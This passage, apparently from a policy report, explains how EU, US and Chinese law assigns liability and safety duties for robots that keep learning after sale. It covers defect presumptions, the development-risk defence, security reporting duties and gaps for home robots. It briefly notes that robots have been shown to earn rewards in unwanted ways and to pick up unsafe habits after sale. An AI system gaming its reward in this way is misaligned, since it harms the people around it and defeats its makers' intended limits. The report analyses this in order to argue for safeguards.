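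For the January robots, software counts as a product, whether it comes inside the robot or separately. The patient has to prove that she suffered damage, that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the damage. She doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold.

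Most patients would be unable to prove that a robot's neural network was defective, so the European Union made defects easier to prove. Once a patient's claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the robot was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply, if the patient shows that the robot didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if she shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If technical complexity otherwise makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that the robot was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

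A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence fails if the defect was caused by software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control, and being able to send updates counts as control. A company that sends its robots a new policy every Sunday therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that they learned to lean on chairs during a hospital's lunch hour, after they were sold. It is less certain whether the defence fails when a robot learns offline and its manufacturer can no longer update it.

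The manufacturer also avoids liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence is the legal counterpart of the responsibility gap, but it is narrower because it depends on what science made discoverable, not on what the company knew. For a robot that the company still controls, that includes knowledge that emerges after the sale. The defence might work for a specific habit that no test could have revealed, but it should fail if the defect is the lack of limits on learning, since researchers have long published examples of robots earning rewards in unwanted ways. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defence, or introduce new exclusions for particular kinds of product where the public interest justifies it.

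Other people's mistakes don't reduce what the patient can claim from the manufacturer of a defective robot. If hospital staff had taped over a sensor, she could still claim the full amount, and the manufacturer could then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. A hospital that substantially modifies the robots without the manufacturer's consent and puts them back into use can become liable as their manufacturer.

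The Directive covers injury, recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It excludes property used only for work, so it would cover a crushed hearing aid but not the hospital's broken plates. If a robot records two patients discussing a diagnosis, data protection law applies instead.

### Security duties after the sale

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software and a data connection. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller report within 72 hours. From December 2027, they may not sell products with known exploitable flaws, and they must give researchers a contact for reporting new ones and provide security updates for at least five years in most cases.

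Under these rules, a company could hardly ignore a researcher's emails for weeks, as Pudu reportedly did. It would also have to check that each patch complies with the machinery rules.

### The United States and China

The United States has no general equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. Under federal workplace law, employers must keep their workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. OSHA enforces this duty, along with rules on machine guards and other matters, but has no standard specifically for robots. The duty protects employees, such as kitchen workers, but not other people nearby, such as patients.

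The patient would usually sue under state product liability law. In many states, she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design, such as a gripper that can't hold a coffee pot, could have reduced a foreseeable risk. American courts already give claimants wide access to a company's records, and juries can award large sums. Both give manufacturers a strong reason to be careful, but mostly after somebody has been hurt.

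Voluntary standards address some of what the law leaves open before an accident happens. The American version of ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and UL 3300 covers service robots in homes and public places. A court or OSHA may still treat these standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

China has moved quickly to write standards for humanoid robots. In 2026, a committee under its industry ministry published a standards system for humanoids and embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical body. The system sets out which standards the industry needs, including ones for components, computing, complete machines, safety and ethics. It coordinates many companies' work but doesn't by itself make any robot safer. Chinese standards are either mandatory or recommended, and recommended ones carry the letters GB/T. China's 2025 security standard for service robots is only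 recommended.

Chinese product liability law also makes producers pay without proof of carelessness, except for defects that no one could have detected with the scientific knowledge available when the product entered circulation. Producers must act on defects they discover later, for example by issuing warnings or recalls. The EU's version of the exception is stricter for a robot that keeps learning, because it also counts scientific knowledge that becomes available while the manufacturer still controls the robot.

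### Robots that keep learning at home

People may have less legal protection from a robot at home than from a similar one in hospital. The European Union's Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. This exclusion clearly applies to robot vacuums and might also apply to a domestic robot with an arm and Wi-Fi. The low-voltage and radio directives have no specific rules on machines that learn.

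The AI Act may also let a home robot reach the market without any outsider assessing how it learns, even though it works around children with no trained supervisor present. The European Union specified in the Omnibus that AI doesn't become high-risk just because the product containing it needs an independent check for something like radio interference.

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation fills part of this gap by requiring consumer products to be safe and listing learning functions among the things to consider when assessing safety. The new liability rules also apply. But neither the regulation nor the liability rules include the most important safeguard for a robot that learns, which is the Machinery Regulation's specific limit on acting beyond a defined task and space.

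### The case for and against stricter rules

The case for stricter rules is that diners and children can't judge a robot's safety for themselves, and manufacturers have an interest in overrating it. Liability helps less than it seems to, because compensation doesn't undo an injury such as a scald, and some injured people never sue. A start-up may also go bankrupt after its first serious accident, since the Directive doesn't require manufacturers to carry insurance.

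Opponents reply that nobody yet knows how to certify a robot that keeps learning. An assessor can test its brakes, but can't observe it for the hundreds of thousands of hours needed to show that it rarely injures people. A certificate might only make people trust the robot too much. If every weekly update needed approval, the manufacturer would need 52 assessments a year and would probably send fewer updates, including ones that make the robot safer. Small companies would struggle most with the cost, and patients who could use help at home would wait longer for it.

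These objections are weaker against approving the limits within which a robot may change than against approving every version of it. An assessor can check that the learning software can't alter the speed limit, that the gripper can't hold a knife and that the robot can return to an earlier policy. Most of these findings would stay valid as the robot changes. The EU could require such a check for any robot that learns after sale and works among the public or in homes, even if its safety functions are conventional. Before 2028, it could also require manufacturers to insure these robots and report serious incidents, since neither requirement depends on knowing how to certify a neural network.
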